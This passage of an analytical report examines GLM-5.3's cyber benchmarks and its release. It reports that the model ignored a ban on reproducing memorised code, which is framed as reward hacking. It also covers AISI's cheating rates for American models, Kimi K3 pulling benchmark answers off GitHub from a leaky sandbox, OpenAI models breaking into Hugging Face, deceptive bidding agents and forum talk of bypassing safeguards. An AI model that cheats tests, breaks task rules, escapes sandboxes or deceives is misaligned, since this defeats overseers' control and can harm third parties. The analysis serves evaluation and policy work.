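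Cutoff dates have other weaknesses when testers use real vulnerabilities. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) points out that research or working exploits may circulate before a vulnerability is officially published. Testing only on new flaws also leaves out old ones that are still common in company networks. The review suggests randomising the names in a benchmark and adding canaries, distinctive strings that help detect whether a developer trained a model on the benchmark.

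Changing the names in the code would make it harder to match a line word for word, but a model might still recognise the structure of a well-known program. Canaries can't help if developers have already trained on a popular open-source project. Unfamiliar code or a thorough rewrite would work better for a test like Irregular's, but both take more work.

### Public code and private code

Recall is arguably part of the skill. A security reviewer who has spent years with a project is better at finding its flaws, and that experience counts as part of the reviewer's ability. Much real security work involves well-known open-source software. If GLM-5.3 can recall that software's code, an attacker or defender using the model would benefit. The score is more likely to mislead a bank that wants to know how the model would perform on private code that was not in its training data.

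The shortcut in Irregular's test works only if the model has seen a version without the flaw. An undiscovered vulnerability in a public project is often already in the version the model learned, so comparing that version with the current code would not reveal it. Knowing the project could still help the model, for instance by letting it understand quickly how the parts fit together.

Remembering a program's public code helps a model most when someone has altered the program or is running an outdated copy. A model that remembers a later, repaired version might notice that the repair is missing. But because that version is public, an ordinary file-comparison tool could find the difference more reliably. Irregular's score may therefore overstate how well GLM-5.3 would find new vulnerabilities, even in code it knows well.

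## The tests in which GLM-5.3 broke an explicit instruction

GLM-5.3 was free to use whatever it remembered in the bug-finding tests. In a separate set of tests, Irregular explicitly told the model not to output code reproduced from memory. According to Pogorelec, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers.

The press accounts give no rate. Pogorelec and AsiaOne both write that the model broke the instruction "repeatedly", but neither reports how many runs there were, what the tasks involved or exactly how Irregular worded the instruction. "Repeatedly" could mean 5 violations in 200 runs, or 150 violations. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, so only Irregular's side is public.

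Even a rate would mean little without knowing how often GLM-5.3 copies memorised code when there is no ban. If the ban cut copying from 60% of runs to 10%, the instruction would mostly work, but if it cut copying only to 55%, the instruction would be close to useless. The 80% figure can't serve as the baseline because it comes from the bug-finding tests.

The length of the copied passages matters too. Programmers write many short pieces of code the same way, so one matching line proves little, but a hundred matching lines with the same comments and odd variable names almost certainly come from memory.

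### Reward hacking

Irregular's researchers classed this as reward hacking, according to Pogorelec, because GLM-5.3 got the right answers by ignoring a restriction the test depended on. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward hacking occurs when an attempt scores well without doing what the developer wanted. For example, a model that is supposed to write a sorting program might instead store the expected results of the grader's checks in its code.

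Programming tasks are especially prone to this because the grader often checks only whether the code passes or fails. Z.ai made the same point in its report on GLM-5.2, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal website that quotes the report.

Training that scores only the final answer can make a model break rules more often, even if it rarely does so at first. For example, a model might break a no-copying rule in 20% of its attempts, and get the right answer in 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. Out of 100 attempts, 18 that break the rule and 24 that follow it earn a reward, so rule-breaking makes up 43% of the rewarded attempts. If the model's behaviour shifts to match after each round, the share rises to 69% in the second round and 87% in the third. Real training changes behaviour more gradually, but in the same direction.

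A grader that withholds the reward whenever it detects a violation can reverse this, but in this example it would have to detect more than two thirds of violations. If it detected exactly two thirds, copying would earn a reward in 30% of attempts, the same as following the rule.

Irregular warned that rewarding such answers in future training could reinforce instruction violations. It is harder to say whether past training made GLM-5.3 behave this way. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used separate AI agents as graders and accepted a grader's verdict only if the grader passed a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. A grader could meet this condition and still fail to notice that a correct solution broke a rule.

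Z.ai also studied reward hacking and tried to prevent it. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes one programming benchmark in which the company used fixed rules and a language model to guard against actions such as unauthorised downloads. Such checks can catch a model that fetches an answer from outside, but would probably miss one that has memorised it.

It is therefore fair to call what GLM-5.3 did "reward hacking", but less certain that post-training caused it. Z.ai could check by running Irregular's tests on versions of the model saved before and during post-training. An increase in violations over that period would be good evidence that it did.

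### Other explanations

GLM-5.3 may be unable to detect reliably when it is reproducing memorised code. A language model produces memorised and new code in the same way, one small piece of text at a time, and nothing in the text marks where a passage came from. A reviewer can compare the output with the original file, but the model usually has no copy to check against.

The word-for-word copying is thus good evidence that the model recalled the code, but not that it recognised the code as recalled. The way it used the code is better evidence of recognition. If it compared the remembered code with an altered file to find the difference, it was treating the remembered code as the original, which would be hard to do without some indication that the code came from memory. The model may also have said in some transcripts that it remembered the code, since AI programming agents sometimes did so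 in earlier research. The press accounts do not describe the transcripts in this much detail.

The wording of the ban could also have caused a misunderstanding. Models like GLM-5.3 write out their reasoning before they answer, so if the remembered code appeared only in the reasoning, the model may have interpreted "output" as only the final answer.

GLM-5.3 may also have lost track of the instruction. In a long task, it may be tens of thousands of words back by the time the model starts to write code, and models can give too little weight to text that far back. Some harnesses also drop or condense older text to save space. In one of its own tests of GLM-5.3, Z.ai used what it calls a context management strategy that limited the text in front of the model to 300,000 tokens, or pieces of words.

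Irregular found that the previous model, GLM-5.2, had its main weakness in sustaining long chains of dependent steps, which makes this explanation more plausible. But GLM-5.3 did better on that kind of work, and it is unclear whether the instruction tests were long enough for the problem to arise.

Testers could check for a misunderstanding by stating in the ban that it also covers the model's reasoning. They could separate the remaining explanations by changing one condition at a time, with roughly these results:

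| Change to the test | The model puts the answer before the rule | The model can't recognise recall | The model loses track of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the ban just before the model writes code | Little change | Little change | Far fewer violations |
| Set tasks in which remembered code does not help | Far fewer violations | Little change | Little change |
| Have the model sort passages into remembered and new | Mostly correct | Little better than guessing | Mostly correct |

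Tasks in which memory doesn't help would test Irregular's explanation most directly, because a model that copies to get the answer would have no reason to copy. For the sorting exercise, testers would need passages whose origin they know, such as famous open-source files mixed with code written after the model's training. They should also keep the exercise separate from any question about whether the model broke a rule, since models are unreliable at reporting their own violations.

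More than one explanation may be true. For example, GLM-5.3 might lose track of the ban in long tasks and ignore it in short ones. The published results somewhat support Irregular's reading, because the copied code helped the model reach correct answers, but remembered code would also help a model that couldn't recognise when it was recalling something.

Why GLM-5.3 broke the instruction matters to anyone who wants to use the model. If it cannot recognise when it is recalling something, this failure is little evidence of whether it would obey an instruction to leave a customer database alone, because it can see which database that is. If it puts getting the correct answer ahead of following instructions, it may break any rule that stands in the way.

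### Harmful requests, broken rules and loss of control

GLM-5.3 accepted all 13 of Irregular's attack scenarios. A model that carries out a cyberattack on request is obeying its user, so whether GLM-5.3 should have refused is a question about its safeguards. Cheating and escaping are different problems, although headlines can make all three sound like one.

GLM-5.3 broke a task rule when it copied code from memory. It stayed within the test and pursued the legitimate goal it had been assigned, but it used a forbidden method.

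A model acts outside its operator's control when it reaches systems or takes actions the operator has not authorised, particularly if the operator does not notice or can't stop it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found such a case on July 28, 2026, when its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The press accounts of Irregular's instruction tests describe nothing like this.

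Rule-breaking can still turn into a loss of control if a model has enough access. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model that was given a test AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept looking for ways to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. It caused no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. Irregular's instruction tests do not show whether GLM-5.3 would go that far.

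### Reuters' review of Chinese models

GLM-5.3's behaviour has many precedents. In the Reuters investigation *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, published on September 29, Baptista and Chen (2026) identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents built on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. They examined more than 200 documents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with China's AI industry. Most of the cases come from controlled experiments, many designed to provoke failures, so they are better evidence of what the agents can do than of how often they do it in ordinary use.

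In one experiment, researchers from three universities and the 360 AI Security Lab had agents bid for simulated contracts. They told each agent what its product could do and what the customer needed. The agents made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 88% with Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. The researchers must have measured that increase differently, since adding 20 points to any of the three rates would put it above 100%. American models in the same study produced similar results.

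Another study is closer to Irregular's test because it also examined what agents do when the proper way to finish a task is blocked. It tested 11 agents, built on Chinese and American models, on tasks with broken tools, missing files and other obstacles. Agents of both kinds hid their failures by guessing at answers, substituting other sources, simulating results or fabricating files. A check for correctness would catch many fabricated results, but it would pass GLM-5.3's work because the model reached correct answers.

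Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that the Chinese cases were "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems". He did not think they were particularly dangerous at current levels of ability, but he expected such misbehaviour to become more competent and harder to respond to.

### Whether a Chinese model had escaped

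Baptista and Chen found no evidence that agents built on Chinese models had "independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown". A month later, AsiaOne reported the finding as no evidence that the agents had independently escaped their operators' control. The two statements are not equivalent, and an incident from early August is hard to reconcile with Baptista and Chen's version.

The American security firm Frontier Security was testing the defensive skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, when the model got online. It downloaded the benchmark's answers from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and read the solution. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) gives this account and credits Wired with reporting it first.

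"Broke out" is a strong term, because someone had left the test environment's outgoing internet connection open by mistake. Kimi K3 examined its surroundings, found that it could reach GitHub and used the connection. It did not attack anyone, and there is no sign that it resisted shutdown. The Next Web does not mention any instruction to stay offline, so the case that Kimi K3 broke a rule is weaker than the case that GLM-5.3 did.

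Reuters' original statement is therefore correct only if "escaped" excludes a model that uses a connection its testers left open. That definition is defensible, but it would also exclude some of the incidents involving American models. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026) points out that badly configured test environments contributed to several of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. The clearer difference is that some American models went on to attack real systems, which Kimi K3 did not have to do because the answers were on a public website.

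The version about operators' control fits the incident somewhat better. Frontier had not meant to let the model online, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that Frontier couldn't stop the test. More serious Chinese cases may also have occurred without companies disclosing them. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Reuters that incidents in China might not be publicly reported.

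Frontier and AISI disagreed about who was to blame for the open connection. Frontier had built the test with Inspect, AISI's free software for testing AI models. AISI called the firm's claims inaccurate and irresponsible, and said that users must configure the software for their own needs. According to 衡宇, Frontier replied that it had used the default settings. The dispute is about how the test was set up, and does not change the account of how Kimi K3 got its answers.

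### Rule-breaking in American models

In July 2026 AISI reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it had examined for cheating sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, argued that the incident showed Kimi K3 lacked safeguards that other advanced models usually have. AISI's results give reason to doubt that contrast, at least for cheating on tests.

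The models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer environment. AISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model took a shortcut that was outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly prohibited. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions and probing the testing software for the answer. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, these were the rates:

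| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

An automated monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so AISI treats these rates as minimums. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and suspects that the details of each model's training matter a good deal.

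The results also bear on the competing explanations for GLM-5.3's behaviour. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI says some may have misunderstood what the rules permitted. In other cases, a model explicitly considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. Models can therefore break rules either through misunderstanding or knowingly, even within one set of tests. The press accounts of Irregular's work quote no comparable reasoning from GLM-5.3.

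These rates show that rule-breaking is common in leading American models, so there is no reason to treat it as a Chinese trait. They can't be used to judge whether GLM-5.3 breaks rules more often than those models, because its own rate is missing and a ban on using memory may be harder to follow than a ban on searching the internet.

### Irregular's advice to adopters

Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it broader access or more autonomy. It recommends checking whether the model obeyed instructions as well as whether its answers were correct, and monitoring its reasoning alongside its actions and results. It also says that misbehaviour calls for more caution in models that are better at hacking.

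Scoring correct answers and rule-breaking separately can change the result greatly. If a model gives 80 correct answers out of 100 but breaks the rules in 50 of those 80, it has succeeded within the rules only 30 times. An organisation that looks only at the 80 might give the model work that it can't do under the intended restrictions.

A tester can easily miss violations in a short trial. A model that breaks a rule in 10% of runs, roughly the rate AISI found, has about a 35% chance of completing ten independent runs without a violation (0.9 to the tenth power). After 30 runs, the chance is about 4%. If the violation rate were 1%, a tester would need about 300 runs to be equally confident of seeing at least one. The trial also has to include tasks in which breaking the rule would help, because the model may not break it otherwise.

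Anyone who runs GLM-5.3 can record all the text it produces, including its reasoning, because it is an open-weight model, whereas even AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. But the institute also found that models often did not mention their cheating in their reasoning. Reading the reasoning may also become less useful, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that visible reasoning is becoming a less informative guide to what models are doing.

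Adopters who enforce rules technically can rely less on reasoning. After the Kimi K3 incident, Frontier recommended that testers block network access by default, permit only the connections a task needs and check what the model actually did. The same precautions make sense in ordinary use. Xbow, a company whose AI agents search consenting clients' systems for security holes, once forgot to switch on its guardrails in a laboratory test. Its agent broke into a system, stole credentials and used them to explore the target's Slack workspace, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

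Such barriers would not have stopped GLM-5.3 from copying memorised code, because that required no connection or extra permission. A company that wants to keep copied code out of its products, for example for licensing reasons, would have to compare the model's output with public code. The comparison would still miss cases in which the model used memorised code to find an answer but left that code out of the final text.

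## Z.ai's own tests and its delayed release of the weights

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it published its own test scores for the model. In those tests, GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's strongest model at finding software flaws but was well behind it at exploiting them. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that it started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training.

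Developers produce a base model by training it to predict text, which is usually the most expensive stage of training. Z.ai focused on the next stage, giving the model a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces to practise in. According to the business news site KrASIA, it designed some tasks to resemble several days' work by a senior engineer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company needed more workspaces than its developers could build, so it had AI agents build some too.

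The training method also split the records of long attempts into condensed segments, so the model could learn from long tasks as well as short ones. On Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests work done through typed commands, the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3. This training may help explain why GLM-5.3 could finish some of Irregular's scenarios where GLM-5.2 had stalled.

Press reports put the model's size at either 743 billion or 753 billion parameters. The lower figure, reported by KrASIA, came from Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie. The model card lists 753 billion for the downloadable files, so that is the better figure. Tang may have left out an auxiliary layer that only speeds up text generation. The model uses about 40 billion of its parameters for each piece of text, so it takes less computation to run than a model of the same size that uses all of them.

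### What Z.ai meant by "emergent"

Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3's "emergent" cyber capabilities. In AI research, "emergent" usually describes an ability that a model gains as developers scale it up, without being directly trained for it. But Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically worked to improve the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, by training it on cyber tasks in controlled environments.

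The model card claims only that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as Z.ai scaled up post-training, which could be true even if Z.ai trained for that ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai deliberately added data and workspaces that rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that this skill improved as intended. The model's ability to build exploits then improved more than Z.ai had aimed for. That ability was also at least partly trained, because the article attributes the improvement to the model pursuing rewards that were available for exploiting vulnerabilities.

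"Emergent" fairly describes Z.ai's surprise at the exploits, but it is misleading if it suggests that the ability came from ordinary programming practice alone. If the skill depends on cyber tasks, other developers can avoid it by leaving those tasks out of training, but if programming practice is enough, any company that improves a model's coding will also improve its hacking. Training a second copy of the model without the cyber tasks would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

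### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Z.ai published results from CyberGym and ExploitBench, both described earlier, and from a third security test, ExploitGym. ExploitGym contains 869 timed tasks in which a model has to develop working attacks on ordinary programs, the V8 engine or the Linux kernel.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
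| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 tasks | 105 tasks | 181 tasks | 216 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks | 293 tasks |

Sources disagree about which Anthropic model the table describes. Baptista and Chen's Reuters report on the launch and KrASIA both attribute the scores to Mythos 5, but the model card labels them "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". Baptista and Chen describe Mythos as a version of Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. If the scores came from the version with safeguards, refusals may have lowered them, and GLM-5.3 could be further behind Mythos than the table suggests.

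GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym, about 11 of the 1,507 vulnerabilities, is too small to mean much. Z.ai ran its model only once on each vulnerability. Even if the tasks were a random sample, each score would have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.7-point gap between the two models. DeepSeek's latest model scored 83.3%, so four models from four companies are within 1.2 points of one another. The test may be near its ceiling, with mostly very hard or faulty tasks left. Similar scores on CyberGym do not show that the models would be equally good at finding flaws in unfamiliar code.

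The scores of Z.ai's earlier models also suggest a ceiling. The Italian technology company Noze, in an article also titled *GLM-5.3*, reports their scores on the benchmark's public leaderboard as 23.5% for GLM-4.7, 43.2% for GLM-5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1. The next two increases, to 77.2% and 84.5%, were much smaller.

The gap is much wider on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 averaged about 8.7 points and Mythos 12.5 when their scores are converted to the benchmark's 16-point scale. The average does not show how often GLM-5.3 got outside V8's sandbox. For each vulnerability, Z.ai counted anything the model achieved in at least one of three rounds, which produces a higher score than averaging the rounds would. Other testers, with different settings, got different ExploitBench scores for the same model.

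Noze also points to the ExploitBench paper's finding that, depending on the model, only 36.4% to 83.1% of the points came through the vulnerability the task intended. The models earned the rest by reaching the same result another way. The difference would not matter to an attacker, but these points are weaker evidence that a model can exploit a particular flaw it has been given.

GLM-5.3 also gained less from extra time on ExploitGym. With six hours instead of two, it completed 24% more tasks, while Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed about 36% more. It trailed Mythos by 76 tasks at two hours and by 117 at six. GLM-5.3 probably got stuck more often on tasks that the other two could still solve with more work.

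According to KrASIA, Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at reviewing code and at finding and verifying vulnerabilities than at deeper exploitation or complete attack and defence operations. One likely reason is that triggering a flaw gives quick, clear feedback, because the program crashes. An exploit then needs several more controlled steps, and a model can make progress on them without any obvious sign of it.

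The model card also describes the gains over GLM-5.2 as largest further up the exploitation chain, but that depends on how they are measured. The ExploitBench score more than doubled and the two-hour ExploitGym count more than tripled, while the CyberGym score could not have doubled because GLM-5.2 had already reached 77.2%. GLM-5.3 eliminated about 32% of GLM-5.2's failures on CyberGym, 40% of its missing points on ExploitBench and only 9% of its failures on the two-hour version of ExploitGym. GLM-5.3 did get better at exploits, but these results don't show that it improved faster there than at finding flaws.

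### How Z.ai ran the tests

Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with the model's reasoning set to its highest level. It gave the model no web search and limited its internet access to a short list of sites needed to install software. For CyberGym, it also deleted the projects' version history. These precautions stop the model from looking up answers, but it could still recall any it saw in training. CyberGym's vulnerabilities became public between 2017 and April 2025, and Z.ai has not disclosed when GLM-5.3's training data ends. Outsiders therefore can't separate its scores on vulnerabilities it may have seen in training from its scores on newer ones.

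Z.ai calculated each model's working time in ExploitGym from a standard speed instead of using clock time. It set the speed at 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, then added the time taken by other operations. In a second article on *GLM-5.3*, Noze takes this to mean that the models had equal token budgets. The model card's wording better fits a different reading, in which Z.ai divided the number of tokens each model produced by its standard speed. Under that reading, two hours would allow GLM-5.3 up to 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 up to 288,000.

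On that reading, GLM-5.3 leads Kimi K3, which completed 36 tasks in two hours, partly because it is faster. The method is defensible because a faster model is more useful to someone in a hurry, but it does not separate skill from speed. Noze also points out that Z.ai does not list the American models among those it ran on ExploitGym. The American models' scores probably come from other tests, which may have measured time differently.

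### The 2,436 vulnerabilities

In addition to the benchmarks, Z.ai searched real software for unknown flaws. It reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, in areas including operating systems, browser engines and network protocols. Some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

Accounts differ on the severity of 1,097 of the flaws. SC Media describes them as medium to high, while Axios describes them as critical or high. Z.ai's public register also lists 1,097 flaws as critical or high, according to Noze's reading of it on August 18. The register is the better authority because Z.ai records the findings there.

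Z.ai had help finding them. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies as partners. Clouditera Security accounts for 1,364 of the register's findings (56%), and a laboratory at Tsinghua for another 325. Axios attributes the discoveries to Z.ai's "GLM models" in general, so earlier versions may have found some of them. It is also unclear how much the partners' experts guided the search or checked the results.

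The checking matters because a crash is often not a new vulnerability. Noze notes that CyberGym once used AI agents to look for unknown flaws and got 759 crashes in repaired software, but manual review found only nine unique new vulnerabilities among them. ChinaTechNews describes Z.ai's 2,436 findings as verified, which would make them much more valuable than a list of crashes. By August 18, however, Z.ai had published details of only 53, or about 2%, and had kept the rest confidential.

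That secrecy is normal, because researchers usually report a flaw privately to a program's developers and publish the details after the developers have had time to fix it. It also meant that outsiders could check very little of the search when Z.ai announced it. The search is good evidence that GLM models can help experienced security teams find flaws on a large scale, but weaker evidence of what GLM-5.3 could find on its own.

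### A delay of two weeks

At launch, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It planned to spend the two weeks before releasing the weights assessing the model's safety and strengthening its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He took this as a sign that "open-weight risk management practices in China are becoming more sophisticated."

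Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It said these measures could distinguish harmful activity from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching or authorised security testing. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users through a "trusted access" programme.

Most of these protections, including trusted access, work only while Z.ai runs the model. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public. The trained refusals come with the weights, but Anthropic later found that simple techniques usually got past the safeguards.

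The restricted period was even shorter for people who did not need the weights. On August 19, five days after the launch, Z.ai opened paid access through its own service at the same price as GLM-5.2, according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost. Z.ai could still screen and monitor those users.

A delay can also give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. In April, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for the company, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. After a flaw is found, developers must write and test a repair, and users must install it. Z.ai's two-week delay may have been enough to test the safeguards, but it cannot have given most organisations much of a head start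 on attackers.

### The weights and the licence

Z.ai released the weights in late August, though the exact day is uncertain. Noze gives August 25, three days before the deadline. But it also writes that users had taken three days to produce the modified versions it saw on September 2, which better fits a release at the very end of the month. The earlier date may be when Z.ai set up the model's page on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, since developers can create a page before opening it to the public.

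By September 2, Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads. The model card later showed 410,074 in one month. Users had also made dozens of compressed versions, which need less memory and are therefore easier for smaller organisations to run.

The licence closely follows the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use, and lets people use, modify, redistribute and sell the model. Z.ai added one condition for companies that sell access to the model itself. Those that, with their affiliates, have revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months must pass a security review by Z.ai before commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review involves. The condition affects only very large cloud providers, and does not apply to companies that build GLM-5.3 into their own products.

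The review does little to protect against hacking, because a criminal group would fall below the threshold and would not ask for permission anyway. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the MIT licence without the extra condition. By September 2, people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the full model.

### The case for releasing the weights

Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to organisations that a few American companies choose. With the launch, it announced an "Open Source Shield" programme to audit selected projects and provide access to the model for defensive work. It also released OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities. Wagner called the approach a kind of "'Project Glasswing' with Chinese characteristics", referring to Anthropic's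 restricted programme for defenders.

Part of the argument for GLM-5.3 is its lower price. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a copy of a Wired report, quotes Guillermo Rauch, head of the web hosting company Vercel, whose engineers had tried the model for finding bugs. He expected it to be "a boon for defensive security work". Organisations can also run the model on their own computers, without sending confidential code to an outside company.

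Z.ai's tests give this argument some support. GLM-5.3 found flaws about as well as its rivals but was worse at exploiting them. That makes it somewhat more useful to defenders, because a defender can repair a flaw without building a full exploit for it, while an attacker usually needs one. Many attackers can do without new exploits, though, by using stolen passwords or other people's tools.

Z.ai's supporters can also point to a real attack that GLM-5.2 helped contain (Shen, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*). In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability on ExploitGym, the benchmark Z.ai later used for GLM-5.3. The models had worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. According to Axios, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, after safeguards on leading American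 models had prevented them from helping.

Hugging Face's experience is strong evidence for one part of Z.ai's case. Investigating an attack involves examining hostile code, which can look like planning an attack, so a model's safeguards may block victims when they most need help. An open-weight model that the defender controls avoids this problem. But Hugging Face needed help with an investigation, and it used GLM-5.2. Its experience is a good reason to give defenders capable models they can rely on, and a weaker one for releasing GLM-5.3, which is much better at building exploits and more than doubles GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench.

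Such defenders can also use closed models if they get approval in advance. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, advises security teams to apply for the company's trusted access programme before they have an incident. That would help a large company with a security team more than a volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software and has never heard of the programme.

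### The case against

Brockman published that advice on August 17, three days after the GLM-5.3 launch. He warned that a new open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model but linked to GLM-5.3's launch page, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Brockman expects AI to favour defenders in the end if they act quickly. OpenAI sells the tools he recommends, so it benefits if companies take the warning seriously. His main example, the Hugging Face attack, came from OpenAI's closed models.

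However, the argument does not depend on OpenAI's motives. AISI, which sells no competing model, makes much the same case and stresses that a release is irreversible. It also argues that the gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare; each capable open-weight release shortens that time.

Withholding GLM-5.3 would achieve little if attackers could get an equally good model elsewhere. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, described GLM-5.3 as a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber capabilities. Even if that proliferation is inevitable, it could still take time. In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, so the release did give attackers something they could not simply download before.

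The same figures weaken the suggestion in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* that the alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. The suggestion is based on July tests by American and British government testers, in which Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. Those tests can't show that GLM-5.3 is harmless, because Kimi K3 is a weaker model and was tested a month before GLM-5.3 came out.

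Some people who fear open-weight hacking tools still want defenders to use them. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that nobody can put AI agents "back in the bottle" and that defenders should have them throughout their networks before attackers make similar use of them. This is persuasive advice for defenders now that the weights are public, but it is a less persuasive reason for having released them after two weeks, because Z.ai could have supplied defenders through its own service for several months first.

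### Misuse of GLM models

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that soon after GLM-5.2's release in June, users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards. Some had found that very simple requests were enough. A threat analyst told Axios that criminals who buy specialised malicious chatbots could now make their own from the downloaded model and use it for fraud and deceptive emails.

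These reports document interest in misusing the model and attempts to do so, but no specific attack that succeeded because of it. In June, before GLM-5.3 existed, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that many AI-made exploits and malicious programs in real use were not very good, and that most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. In August, researchers at the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but Axios does not say which model the agents used.

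The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance. OpenAI can detect and ban a customer who uses ChatGPT for an attack, and it has records of what happened. Nobody has such records for a model running on an attacker's own computer. Investigators would have to infer the model's use from what the attacker left behind, and code written by GLM-5.3 may look much like code from any other model. Misuse of open-weight models could therefore become common well before anyone documents it.

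### Z.ai's response and its next model

Z.ai does not appear to have publicly answered the findings of Irregular, Anthropic or the US government. It also did not reply in June when Axios asked about a suggestion by the software company Graphistry that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal copy of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, trained on their output. Z.ai's silence leaves open questions it could answer, such as whether it saw GLM-5.3 break instructions during its own safety tests, but is not evidence that the criticisms are right.

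On November 23, Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.4. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that it is available through the company's subscription for programmers and can interpret images. GLM-5.3 handles only text. According to 罗's *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (2026), Z.ai also changed the architecture so that the new model runs information through the same set of layers repeatedly, and the company rates the model's intelligence as comparable to that of models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

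GLM-5.4 has a different architecture from GLM-5.3, so it may be better or worse at both hacking and following instructions, and testers will have to assess it separately. 第一财经's *AI进化速递* (2026) reported that Z.ai might release another model, with 3 trillion parameters, in December.

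## The US government's assessment and the gap to American models

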